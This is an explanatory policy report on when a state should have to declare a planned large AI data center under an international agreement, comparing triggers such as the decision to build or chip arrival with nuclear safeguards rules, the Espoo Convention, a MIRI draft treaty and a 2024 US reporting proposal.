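# Advance Notification of Planned AI Data Centers under an International Agreement

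## How a large AI data center is built, and when it could be declared

Advance notification is a duty on a state to tell its treaty partners, or an international agency, about a facility before it exists or operates. The best-known example comes from nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material in member states does not go into weapons. Under a rule known as modified Code 3.1, a state must give the agency design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build. An international agreement on AI could put a similar duty on states that host very large data centers, where companies train and run the most capable AI models. When, if ever, should a state have to tell others that it will host such a data center?

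No duty of advance notification is in force for AI, and no published treaty draft appears to spell one out for data center construction. Much of the reasoning about timing therefore has to come from the nuclear precedent, and how well that precedent applies depends on how data centers are planned and built. Governments typically order or license a reactor from the outset, whereas a large AI data center is usually a company's project, and the host government may learn of it later than many of the other parties.

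### Why data centers are a candidate at all

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best current systems, takes a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips wired together to work on a single job. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists five properties that make this computing power ("compute") promising to verify. Developers cannot do without it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are detectable because they occupy space and consume resources in a way that data and algorithms do not. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can measure compute, for instance in operations per second. Few firms control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

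Detectability probably matters most for a duty to declare sites, since a state will hesitate to omit a site that others can see anyway. A large data center's power demand alone is hard to hide. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study of data center economics, that a typical nuclear power plant produces one gigawatt in total and that a 5-gigawatt cluster would use more power than London does on average. They also estimate that the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. A duty to declare would thus fall on few host states, and far more heavily on the United States than on the others.

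Declarations are of little use if nobody can check them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-center-based AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose verification hardware inside the data centers. It seems to follow, though this is an inference from the scheme, that inspectors would want to know about a building before its owner had filled it with running machines.

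The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Treaty partners would therefore learn from a host state's declaration where a cluster is, but not necessarily whose models are trained on it. Governments already worry about such rentals for other reasons. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

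### From a land option to a training run

A project begins when the developer, or a specialist firm working for it, secures land, often through an option, a contract that reserves the right to buy a site later. No government has to be involved, and the name on the contract may reveal nothing about the eventual user. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left this stage out of their timelines because it is typically not public, hard to compare across countries and often handled by third parties. It is also a poor point from which to count a deadline, because the data center may not open for years. The company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after it bought the land.

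At about the same time, the developer asks a utility or grid operator for power. The industry calls such a customer a large load. The request goes into an interconnection queue, the list of projects that want a connection, and the utility decides whether and when to grant it. Getting a grid connection is the hardest step for most operators, so some use generators on site until it comes. Bloom Energy, which sells on-site generation, expects 38% of data centers to have some by 2030; Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the share is likely higher among the largest projects. A site that never requests grid power does not appear in the queue.

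Public authorities usually first become decision-makers at the permit stage, though the authority is often a county or regional planning office, not the ministry that would sign a treaty declaration. Permitting produces documents that outsiders can sometimes read. Developers tend to announce a data center only once they hold a permit, so the press release is a later sign of the project than the land deal or the power request.

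Governments sometimes move first. France has selected ready-to-build sites for large AI data centers. The European Commission's AI Gigafactories program, which is meant to support large clusters across the EU, drew seventy-six nonbinding expressions of interest in June 2025, but more than a year after the program was announced, nobody had begun construction. If a rule had required declaration at the first official plan, many of these projects would have been declared even though none was being built.

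Company boards and lenders decide whether to fund a data center. The largest technology firms can pay out of their own cash flow. Others borrow, and often have to secure the loan before they build, so a delay can force a renegotiation or end the deal. Loan announcements and company filings may reveal the project at this stage, but they give limited information about the final cluster because most of the money goes on equipment that arrives last. Bank of America estimates that servers, chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of capital spending in current AI data centers, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, puts it at around 70%. Until it orders the chips, a developer can still shrink the project or turn it into an ordinary cloud facility without losing most of its budget.

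Construction is the first stage that a foreign government can watch without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI dates the progress of selected large projects partly from satellite images. Some of the work appears earlier in manufacturers' order records. Large transformers, which lower grid voltage to a level customers can use, are custom-made, and buyers in North America now wait more than two years for one on average. A developer who wants power on time may need to order before breaking ground.

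The last stages come close together. The utility or the owner of the on-site generators energizes the building, meaning they connect it to live power, usually one phase at a time. Technicians then install and test the chips. At the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, the first NVIDIA chips arrived in June 2025, and by December the site was running an estimated 100,000 of them. Owners have a strong financial reason to keep this interval short, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100-megawatt facility with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips brings in nearly $200 million a month as it reaches full capacity.

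An imported chip may need an export license, which gives a foreign government a record of it. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. He said Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to build its own supply. Chips that a country makes for itself need no foreign license, so they leave no such record.

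The developer alone decides to start the first training run. From outside, the run may look like any other heavy use of the cluster, which also draws power and gives off heat when it serves a finished model to customers.

Real projects do not follow this order strictly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which gives developers a strong motive to run stages in parallel. Large sites also open in phases, so chips may be training a model in one hall while the next is still under construction. The researchers assume a year between first operation and full capacity.

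### Chips and megawatts

A treaty that covers only "large" data centers needs a unit of size. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which lets a state add up chips of different makes and generations. An inspector outside a building can see its power equipment but not its chips, so the treaty also needs a way to relate power capacity to computing capacity.

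Phillips-Robins and colleagues equate the Abilene site's estimated 100,000 GB200 chips with more than 200 megawatts of AI computing capacity, or a little over 2 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 50,000 chips. Each GB200 contains two graphics processors (GPUs) of a later generation than the H100, so it counts as several H100-equivalents. The exact number depends on which measure of performance the treaty adopts.

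The ratio will not hold for long, because each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. A threshold in megawatts would therefore exempt more computing each year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. Owners also replace their chips, every four years by the study's assumption, so a site could gain a great deal of computing capacity on the same land and power connection, with no new construction to declare.

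### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the event that starts a duty to declare. Four points in the sequence are plausible triggers, and they differ in who learns of the event and in how much about the facility is still undecided when it happens.

| Trigger | Who knows first | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | The developer, then its lenders and the permit office | Size, chips, user, and whether the project happens at all |
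| Start of construction | Contractors, neighbors, anyone with satellite images | Whether the halls will hold AI chips, and how many |
| Arrival of chips | The supplier and the owner, perhaps an export-licensing office | How the owner will use them |
| Start of computing | The operator | What the cluster will do next |

None of these has an obvious date. "Decision to build" fits a government ordering a reactor better than a company that reserves several sites and expects to use one. A treaty would have to specify an event instead, such as the board's vote, the signing of a power contract or the last major permit. The economic literature already has one usable definition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count a project as approved once it has secured all major permits and confirmed how it will get power, so that construction can begin. They chose that point for comparing countries rather than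 for a treaty, but a ministry could check it against documents.

The start of construction is easier to observe, but a drafter would still have to say whether it means clearing the ground or laying foundations. If the duty began when chips arrive, the drafter would have to set a threshold in H100-equivalents, because deliveries to a large site go on for months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if operators lock in delivery schedules far ahead, a delay in power could leave chips sitting in warehouses. A rule that counted only chips inside a finished data center would miss those.

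The start of computing could mean the first test of the hardware or the first large training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related proposal under discussion among computer scientists, in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm that notice before granting access. This is one of the few notification proposals written for AI, but it would require developers to give notice of each training run, whereas the nuclear rule requires states to give notice of a building.

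Whichever trigger a treaty used, the state would be declaring information held by a company. It could declare on time only if its own law required developers, and perhaps utilities and chip suppliers, to report to it first.

### Where the talks stand

International talks on AI have picked up since September 2026, but no agreement so far requires states to declare planned or finished data centers. On September 25 the White House announced a communication channel with China for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing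 advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda covers models and accidents but not data centers.

The Shenzhen meeting produced little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the same briefing, covered in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centers abroad. If that became policy, fewer states would have large clusters to declare.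 He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is a bad sign for a duty to report to an international agency. His next meeting with Xi was set for mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The proposed "Manchester Compact" has four safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*: human control of AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. The duty of openness would require developers to report on what their systems do, but would not require governments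 to disclose what is being built on their territory.

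## The case for declaring at the decision to build

Until the early 1990s, a state could build most of a nuclear plant before it had to give the IAEA any design information. The agency then began requiring this information as soon as a state decided to build, because inspectors needed more time to prepare and Iraq's secret weapons program had shown how little they knew about activities that governments did not declare. Inspectors of large AI data centers would face both problems, so the nuclear rule is the natural model for early declaration. It would need some adjustment because companies plan these buildings, and some may never hold AI chips.

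### Where the deadline sits

A state's duty to report a new nuclear plant comes from its safeguards agreement, a treaty between that state and the IAEA. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges each member without nuclear weapons to conclude one, and these agreements follow a model that the IAEA published in 1972. The model requires a state to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" into a new facility, but it sets no date. The state and the agency fix the time limits in their Subsidiary Arrangements.

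The Subsidiary Arrangements are a technical document with a general part, which covers the whole state, and an attachment for each facility. Code 3.1, in the general part, sets the deadlines for design information. The IAEA and the state can change the document by agreement without amending the treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, does not have to approve it, according to the agency's 2016 guidance for states. National parliaments do not have to ratify it either, according to *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009).

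Each state has its own document, so the deadlines can differ. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons and accepted inspections voluntarily, negotiated a much looser deadline. Under the text in the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), design information on a new British facility was due only 30 days before the facility began operating. If the information was incomplete by then, the parties could agree on a later date.

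An AI agreement could divide its rules in the same way. The treaty would contain the duty to declare, and an annex would set the deadline, the size threshold and the list of documents. Governments could revise the annex without another round of ratification, and they would probably have to revise the threshold often as chips improve. However, a state can later disown a change that its parliament never approved, as Iran tried to do with Code 3.1 in 2007.

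### The original and modified rules

Under original Code 3.1, which dates from 1976, a state had to report a new facility "normally no later than 180 days before" it was due to first receive nuclear material. A government could therefore spend years choosing a site, pouring the foundations and installing equipment, and still comply if it notified the IAEA six months before the first fuel arrived.

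Modified Code 3.1 requires preliminary design information as soon as somebody has taken "the decision to construct or to authorize construction". The earlier of the two decisions triggers this duty. The words "to authorize" matter for AI because they cover plants that others build with the government's permission, as is usual with data centers. For data centers, though, it is harder to say which permission or company vote should count as the decision.

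The two versions are easy to mix up because the modified one contains two 180-day deadlines. A state must send a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and a version showing the plant as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The second deadline is essentially the 1976 one, kept as a late step in a longer series. The steps below come from the IAEA's model text. Their data center counterparts are extrapolations, since no published AI proposal appears to set them out.

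| When the state must report | What it sends the IAEA | Possible counterpart for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as anyone decides to build or authorizes building | Preliminary design information | Location, developer, planned megawatts |
| As the design develops | Further details at each phase | Number of halls, type of cooling, expected chips |
| At least 180 days before construction | Completed questionnaire based on construction plans | Floor plans, power distribution, proposed places for meters |
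| At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Completed questionnaire showing the plant as built | Plans as built, before the first AI chips arrive |
| As soon as anyone decides on a significant change | The proposed change | New halls, more power, a switch to AI chips |

Under one of the model's smaller provisions, a facility already under construction when the safeguards agreement takes effect counts as an existing one, and the state must send its questionnaire within 60 days. An AI agreement would need a similar clause from the start, because many of the largest clusters would already be running or under construction.

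States with very little nuclear material are exempt from most reporting, but those that have accepted the current version of the exemption must still meet the same early deadline and tell the IAEA when they decide to build a facility. The equivalent for AI would be to require every member, including those with no large data center, to report a decision to build one, so that a country planning its first could not claim that the rule did not apply to it.

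Places that use only small amounts of nuclear material, such as hospitals and universities, have a later deadline. The state must report a new one at least 180 days before the material arrives, whatever the date of the decision to build. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise require early declaration only from the largest sites and let smaller ones wait until their chips are on the way.

### Why the IAEA moved the deadline

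According to Acton, 180 days was too short for the IAEA to plan and prepare its safeguards. Before the material arrives, the agency has to examine the design, decide which measurements it needs, negotiate the facility's attachment, install and test equipment, and budget for inspectors. The number of inspectors depends heavily on what the state is building. The 1979 draft for the United Kingdom put the IAEA's routine effort at 48 person-days a year for a graphite-moderated power station and 630 for a plant that reprocesses fuel from fast reactors. Six months is little time to find and train inspectors for such a reprocessing plant, and a new AI inspectorate would start with no trained staff.

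Iraq was the political reason for requiring earlier declaration of nuclear facilities. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) recounts how the IAEA missed Iraq's weapons program even though Iraq did some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The safeguards agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anything else in the country. According to the IAEA's account to member states, its Board reaffirmed in 1992, in the first of several such decisions, that the agency must check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

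The new deadline comes from a Board document of February 1992, *Strengthening of Agency Safeguards – the Provision and Use of Design Information* (GOV/2554/Attachment 2/Rev.2). The Board took note of it, and the IAEA then rewrote Code 3.1 in its model text. Rosenthal and colleagues call this change the most important of those the agency could make quickly under its existing legal powers. Wider access for inspectors needed a new legal instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved only in 1997. States accepted the modified code one by one through an exchange of letters. Acton writes that by 2009 every state with significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons had agreed to it.

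An earlier deadline can help even against a state that means to cheat. Such a state will not announce a secret plant at any stage, but somebody else, such as another state's intelligence service, may find the plant while it is still under construction. Under the original rule, the government could reply that its declaration was not due yet, whereas under the modified rule it has already broken its obligations, and the IAEA does not have to prove what the government meant to do with the plant. In 2009, Iran's president called a newly revealed enrichment plant "perfectly legal", two years after his government had announced its return to the original rule.

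Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that inspectors may never catch a violation directly because the state refuses to cooperate. They suggest that other states could presume a violation from the refusal, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that a treaty could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. A treaty could treat failure to declare a data center under construction the same way.

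The best argument for requiring declaration at the decision to build seems to be that other states could then ask for an explanation while a site's halls were still empty. Suppose satellites show a row of very large halls and a new substation in a country that has declared nothing. If the duty to declare begins only when chips arrive, the government can truthfully answer that it does not yet have to explain the site. By the time it does, the cluster may be only months from running at scale, as the one at Abilene was.

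Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a state has declared and making sure that it has no undeclared large-scale computing, including hidden data centers. An early list would also help with the second task, which is the more difficult one. Satellite images and intelligence are fairly good at showing that something big is under construction, and Harack and colleagues expect such unilateral methods to give states a broad picture of each other's investment in compute and power. Analysts could compare that picture with the list of planned sites and concentrate on any sites missing from the list.

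### From the notice to the finished building

The first notice under modified Code 3.1 can be a very short letter. The IAEA gives "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each" as an example of sufficient detail. A similar data center notice would give a location, a developer and a planned capacity in megawatts. It would disclose much less than many developers publish about their projects once they have a permit.

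The state then fills in a design questionnaire and updates it as the design settles. The questionnaire covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, where nuclear material will be and how it will move, and the procedures for accounting for it. For a data center, the equivalent would cover the layout of the halls, the route of the power from the substation to the racks, the cooling, the network and the owner's inventory of chips.

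Inspectors could use such plans to work out an upper limit on the computing a building can hold, because every chip needs power and cooling. At Abilene's ratio of a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts could supply nearly 25,000 GB200 chips. The limit's accuracy would depend on how well inspectors predict the efficiency of chips that are not yet on the market when the architect draws the plans.

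The IAEA then checks the plans against the building, a process called design information verification. It has the right to do this from before construction until the owner decommissions the plant, and inspectors visit during construction. Early visits matter because contractors later cover up cables, pipes and connecting corridors. At a data center, inspectors would mainly look for halls that are not on the plans.

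Suppose a company declares four 50-megawatt halls, and inspectors find transformers and cable routes for a fifth hall. They could ask about it before anyone had installed a server. The surplus might be innocent, since owners often install spare electrical equipment in case some of it fails or because they plan to expand. Inspectors could judge the explanation far more easily from the plans than from a satellite image of the finished campus.

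Iraq's use of buildings next to inspected ones shows why this check would have to extend beyond the declared hall. Code 3.1 alone does not require that. The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA a map of each nuclear site, with a description of every building on it, and access to all of them. The IAEA tells states that ownership does not affect whether a building belongs on the map. An AI agreement should include the same provision, since several companies may own or rent halls on one campus, and a rule limited to each declared hall would leave neighboring halls unexamined.

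Early notice could save money on monitoring equipment. Cameras and sensors need power, cabling and a place to be mounted, all of which cost less to include in a design than to add to a finished plant. The nuclear industry calls this kind of planning "safeguards by design". Whitlock (2024) describes it as a voluntary practice that moves the discussion earlier but does not replace the duty to report design information. The agency learns from the required report that there is a project to discuss.

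Before a data center's racks are in place, the developer and the inspectors could agree on where to put power meters and devices that could read the traffic between chips. Both sides would also need time to come to trust each device. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-proof enclosures for servers, network taps that both the host and the inspecting states have vetted, and small trusted clusters to analyze the results. All of this equipment has to be manufactured, examined and shipped, and the IAEA warns that equipment held up at customs can delay its own inspections.

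However, early planning may be less necessary for a data center than for a reactor, where radiation makes some areas hard to reach once the plant is running. Baker and colleagues think that owners could retrofit some versions of the taps and sensors to chips already in use. If so, early notice would lower the cost of monitoring but would not be required for it. They also warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Architects cannot leave the right space for a network monitor until engineers know what it will look like.

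A data center's location is hard to change once it is built. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a best practice for verification. A host that puts a large cluster inside a military base has a lasting reason to turn inspectors away. Treaty partners can object to the location in time only if they learn of it while the developer can still choose another site.

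The duty to report continues after the plant opens. A state must tell the IAEA about a significant change as soon as somebody decides to make it, so that the agency can move its cameras or revise its measures. This duty would matter even more for data centers than for reactors, because replacing the chips can add computing power without new construction.

The UK government's draft safeguards regulations for 2026 would require the operator of a "repurposed facility" to submit new preliminary design information to the national regulator once it decides to make the change. A facility counts as repurposed if its purpose, type, design capacity or category of nuclear material changes. Under a similar clause for data centers, a company that converted an ordinary cloud facility to AI training would have to declare it as if it were a new site.

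### How much checking a building can prove

Proposals for AI verification have mostly dealt with what chips compute. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, programs for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. They add that less robust methods, such as satellite images and open-source information, could supplement the layers. Design information verification, which compares a building with its plans, is not one of the six and would presumably belong with these supplementary methods.

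The low rank makes sense. Design checks can establish that a building holds no more than its owner has declared and that the meters are where the parties agreed to put them, but not whether a cluster is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors are better placed because they can track declared material by measuring it, and a plant's design largely determines what it can do with that material. In an AI agreement, early design information would support chip monitoring but prove little without it.

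### A planning-stage duty outside arms control

Outside arms control, states also tell each other about projects before they are built. The 1991 Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental impact assessment with more than forty parties, mostly in Europe, requires a state to notify its neighbors of certain planned projects that are likely to cause significant harm across the border. The state must do this as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The assessment must come before the government decides to authorize the project, so the duty to notify arises earlier than the one in Code 3.1.

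The convention covers private as well as public projects, including refineries and large power stations, which helps answer the objection that states can only give early notice of things they build themselves. A state that expects harm from a project and has received no notice can demand information. If the two governments disagree about whether the project is likely to cause harm, that state can take the question to an inquiry commission. A treaty partner that sees an undeclared data center might want a similar right.

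Data centers are not on the convention's list, but it may cover some of them because of their generators. The list includes combustion plants with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, enough to generate somewhat over 100 megawatts of electricity with gas turbines. A large AI campus near a border with its own gas plant could reach that size. The duty to notify would still depend on likely harm to the neighboring country, and the notice would cover emissions and noise, not computing.

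The convention's membership and purpose are its main limitations as a precedent for AI. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and China is not a party. Neighbors receive the notice so they can comment on the environmental effects, and nobody inspects the building afterwards. Governments may be much less willing to give early notice to a rival that wants to know about their computing power.

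### Where the reactor comparison weakens

An engineer can recognize a reactor from its drawings because nobody combines a core, control rods and a fuel-handling system for another purpose. A data center's drawings are more ambiguous. Very dense power supply and liquid cooling suggest AI, but they also suit scientific supercomputers, and a developer can usually fill the shell with ordinary servers instead. Since the chips are installed last, the owner does not have to commit to AI until long after the decision to build.

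An early rule would therefore lead states to declare some buildings that never hold an AI cluster and to leave out ordinary data centers whose owners switch to AI later. The IAEA's model text partly addresses both problems. When a state is unsure whether a new location counts as a facility, it should consult the agency no later than the decision to build or to use nuclear material there. The duty to report changes would catch a later conversion if the owner told the government.

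Another remedy is to base the duty to notify on what the building could support, regardless of its stated purpose. A treaty could cover any site designed to deliver more than a certain number of megawatts to computing equipment. Governments could check compliance against engineering documents, and a developer could not avoid the rule by calling the project a cloud facility. The list of declared sites would be longer and include many irrelevant entries, which is tolerable if the first notice is a few lines long but much less so if every entry brings a questionnaire and visits from inspectors.

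The questionnaire due 180 days before construction would also suit data centers poorly. Reactor projects spend years in design and licensing, so half a year's notice rarely delays them. A data center developer may finish the detailed plans shortly before breaking ground, or after construction of the first hall has begun, so having to wait 180 days could be expensive. A shorter period, or one that ran alongside the permit process, would keep most of the benefit for inspectors.

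An agreement would also have to specify which states must declare. Modified Code 3.1 applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian plants. The nuclear-weapon states take part on easier terms. Under the United Kingdom's 1979 arrangements, inspections covered only listed facilities, and the European Commission described the list as a unilateral act outside the agreed text. Rosenthal and colleagues report that when states negotiated the Additional Protocol, the United States accepted all of its measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

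The United States and China would have the most AI data centers to declare. Their position is like that of the nuclear-weapon states, and the nuclear record provides little evidence about whether such powers would report their own plans to each other when they decide to build.

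## The case for declaring later, when chips arrive or computing begins

A rule that waited for chips would require less of the United States and China than one that began with the decision to build. Each would declare chips it had or was about to receive, and could keep its plans private. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI much smarter than people until somebody knows how to do it safely. They argue that states should declare chips because chips are what make a data center dangerous, and they do not present the later trigger as a concession to the great powers.

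### Counting chips instead of buildings

The nuclear comparison also supports declaring later. IAEA inspectors mainly track nuclear material, and the original Code 3.1 set its deadline 180 days before that material was due to arrive. Chips are the closest equivalent in an AI data center, because a hall without them cannot train a model, however much power and cooling it has.

Chips are also easier to count than plans. Each is a separate object, usually with a serial number, and Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at a standard level of precision, so different makes can be added together. A planned capacity in megawatts is only a forecast, and the developer may halve it or drop the project. A rule that starts with the decision to build has trouble with abandoned projects and with ordinary cloud facilities that switch to AI. Under a chip count,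 an abandoned project never reaches the list, and a converted facility joins it when the new chips arrive.

Few companies design or make AI chips. NVIDIA designs the vast majority, and most are made with a family of TSMC manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the chips also require. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore count AI chips as they are made, whereas data center construction is spread across many countries and contractors.

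Scher and colleagues admit that China has an emerging chip supply chain of its own, but think monitoring production is quite feasible. Monitoring would also require Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The draft's commentary suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### What the MIRI draft requires

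The draft describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of more capable AI. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The proposal is far stricter than anything governments are discussing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

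The duty to declare applies to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as a cluster if they sit in one place, or if fast connections let them work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. States could keep such clusters only in facilities they had declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's counterpart to the IAEA's inspectorate.

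| Event | Deadline | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement enters into force | Within 120 days | Move all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them |
| The register ages | At least every 90 days | Submit an updated register |
| Somebody plans to move AI chips | At least 14 days before the move | Give notice and wait for approval |
| Somebody plans a training run above 10²² operations | Before the run starts | Submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size, and wait for approval |
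| Somebody plans a new data center | None | Nothing |

The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Broken chips stay on it until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned training run would be impractical for an owner just under the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

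Under the same assumptions, though, a large site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Notice given after such a site had started computing would be nearly useless, so the other duties in the draft have to apply before it starts.

The register alone could not provide that notice, because a cluster that started up the day after an update might be missing from it for three months. The notice of chip transfers fills this gap. It covers moves within a country as well as across borders, and inspectors may observe the chips in transit. The first official notice of a new data center would therefore probably come two weeks before its first chips arrived. Inspectors might learn something earlier, because under the draft they would also monitor chip production and sales, but sales records might not identify the building.

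The draft's articles on training, clusters, chip production and chip use do not oblige states to announce construction. Nor do the fifteen articles of another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gentler path to their treaty, in which the United States and China would begin with voluntary steps. In the second stage, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. This too appears to mean existing data centers.

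The draft does contain rules a developer would want to know about before buying land. Each declared site must be accessible to inspectors, for instance by being within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips over so many sites that inspectors cannot monitor them all, and it must consolidate further if the technical body asks. A prudent government would probably discuss a remote site with the inspectors early, even if it didn't have to.

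Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the first declarations by size. States might declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This order would start with the sites that other states can check most easily. The largest sites are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000 chips, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. However, phasing would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

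### Permission in place of warning

Two weeks would be far too short for the IAEA, which needs time to plan inspections and has no power to keep a reactor shut until its inspectors are ready. The MIRI draft gives its inspectors that power over chips. The technical body must approve each chip transfer in advance. If inspectors cannot be sure, with the methods available, that nobody is using a cluster for a banned purpose, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

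If the inspectors are not ready, the owner's chips sit idle. Idle chips are so expensive that owners would have a strong reason to contact the inspectors long before the deadline. A short formal notice period might therefore still produce a good deal of early notice, at least from companies that meant to comply.

The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is somewhat more lenient. The agency must have the chance to observe a transfer but does not have to approve it. A planned training run may go ahead if the agency does not respond to a report of it within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. Thirty days would be the normal notice for a run, though the text does not set a deadline for giving notice.

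Permission of this kind is intrusive. Under both versions, inspectors could see a developer's training code and data, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to check that the developer had described them truthfully. With a later trigger, a state discloses less in advance but has to let inspectors see more afterwards. A government that would gladly avoid declaring its construction plans may like these inspections much less.

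The draft can also omit notice of construction more safely than most agreements could, because it limits the supply of chips. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, may cap annual production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest expansion. Under such a cap, a new building adds little to a state's computing capacity. An agreement that did not limit production and allowed large training runs would lack this protection, so the MIRI draft is weak evidence that a more modest treaty could do without notice of construction.

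Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that letting chips exist leaves a risk of "breakout", in which a country abandons the agreement and races to build superintelligence before others can respond. If states destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but with the chips in place, other states would have little time to react. Declaration rules would do little to change this. However, a state that kept large empty halls ready for more chips could presumably break out faster than one that had to build them, and the draft's register would not include those halls.

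### Rolling forecasts: the 2024 US proposal

A government could also ask companies for regular reports on their plans for a fixed period ahead. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a system under which companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register 2024).

Companies had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. That much computing power is about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the MIRI draft's definition, more than 6,000 times the draft's limit. The department thought that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and estimated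 the total burden at 5,000 hours of work a year.

Reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that expected to take over a cluster on October 15 would have included it in its April report, but if it expected the cluster one day later, it could have waited until July. The government would have learned of a new cluster three to six months ahead, provided the company's schedule held. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

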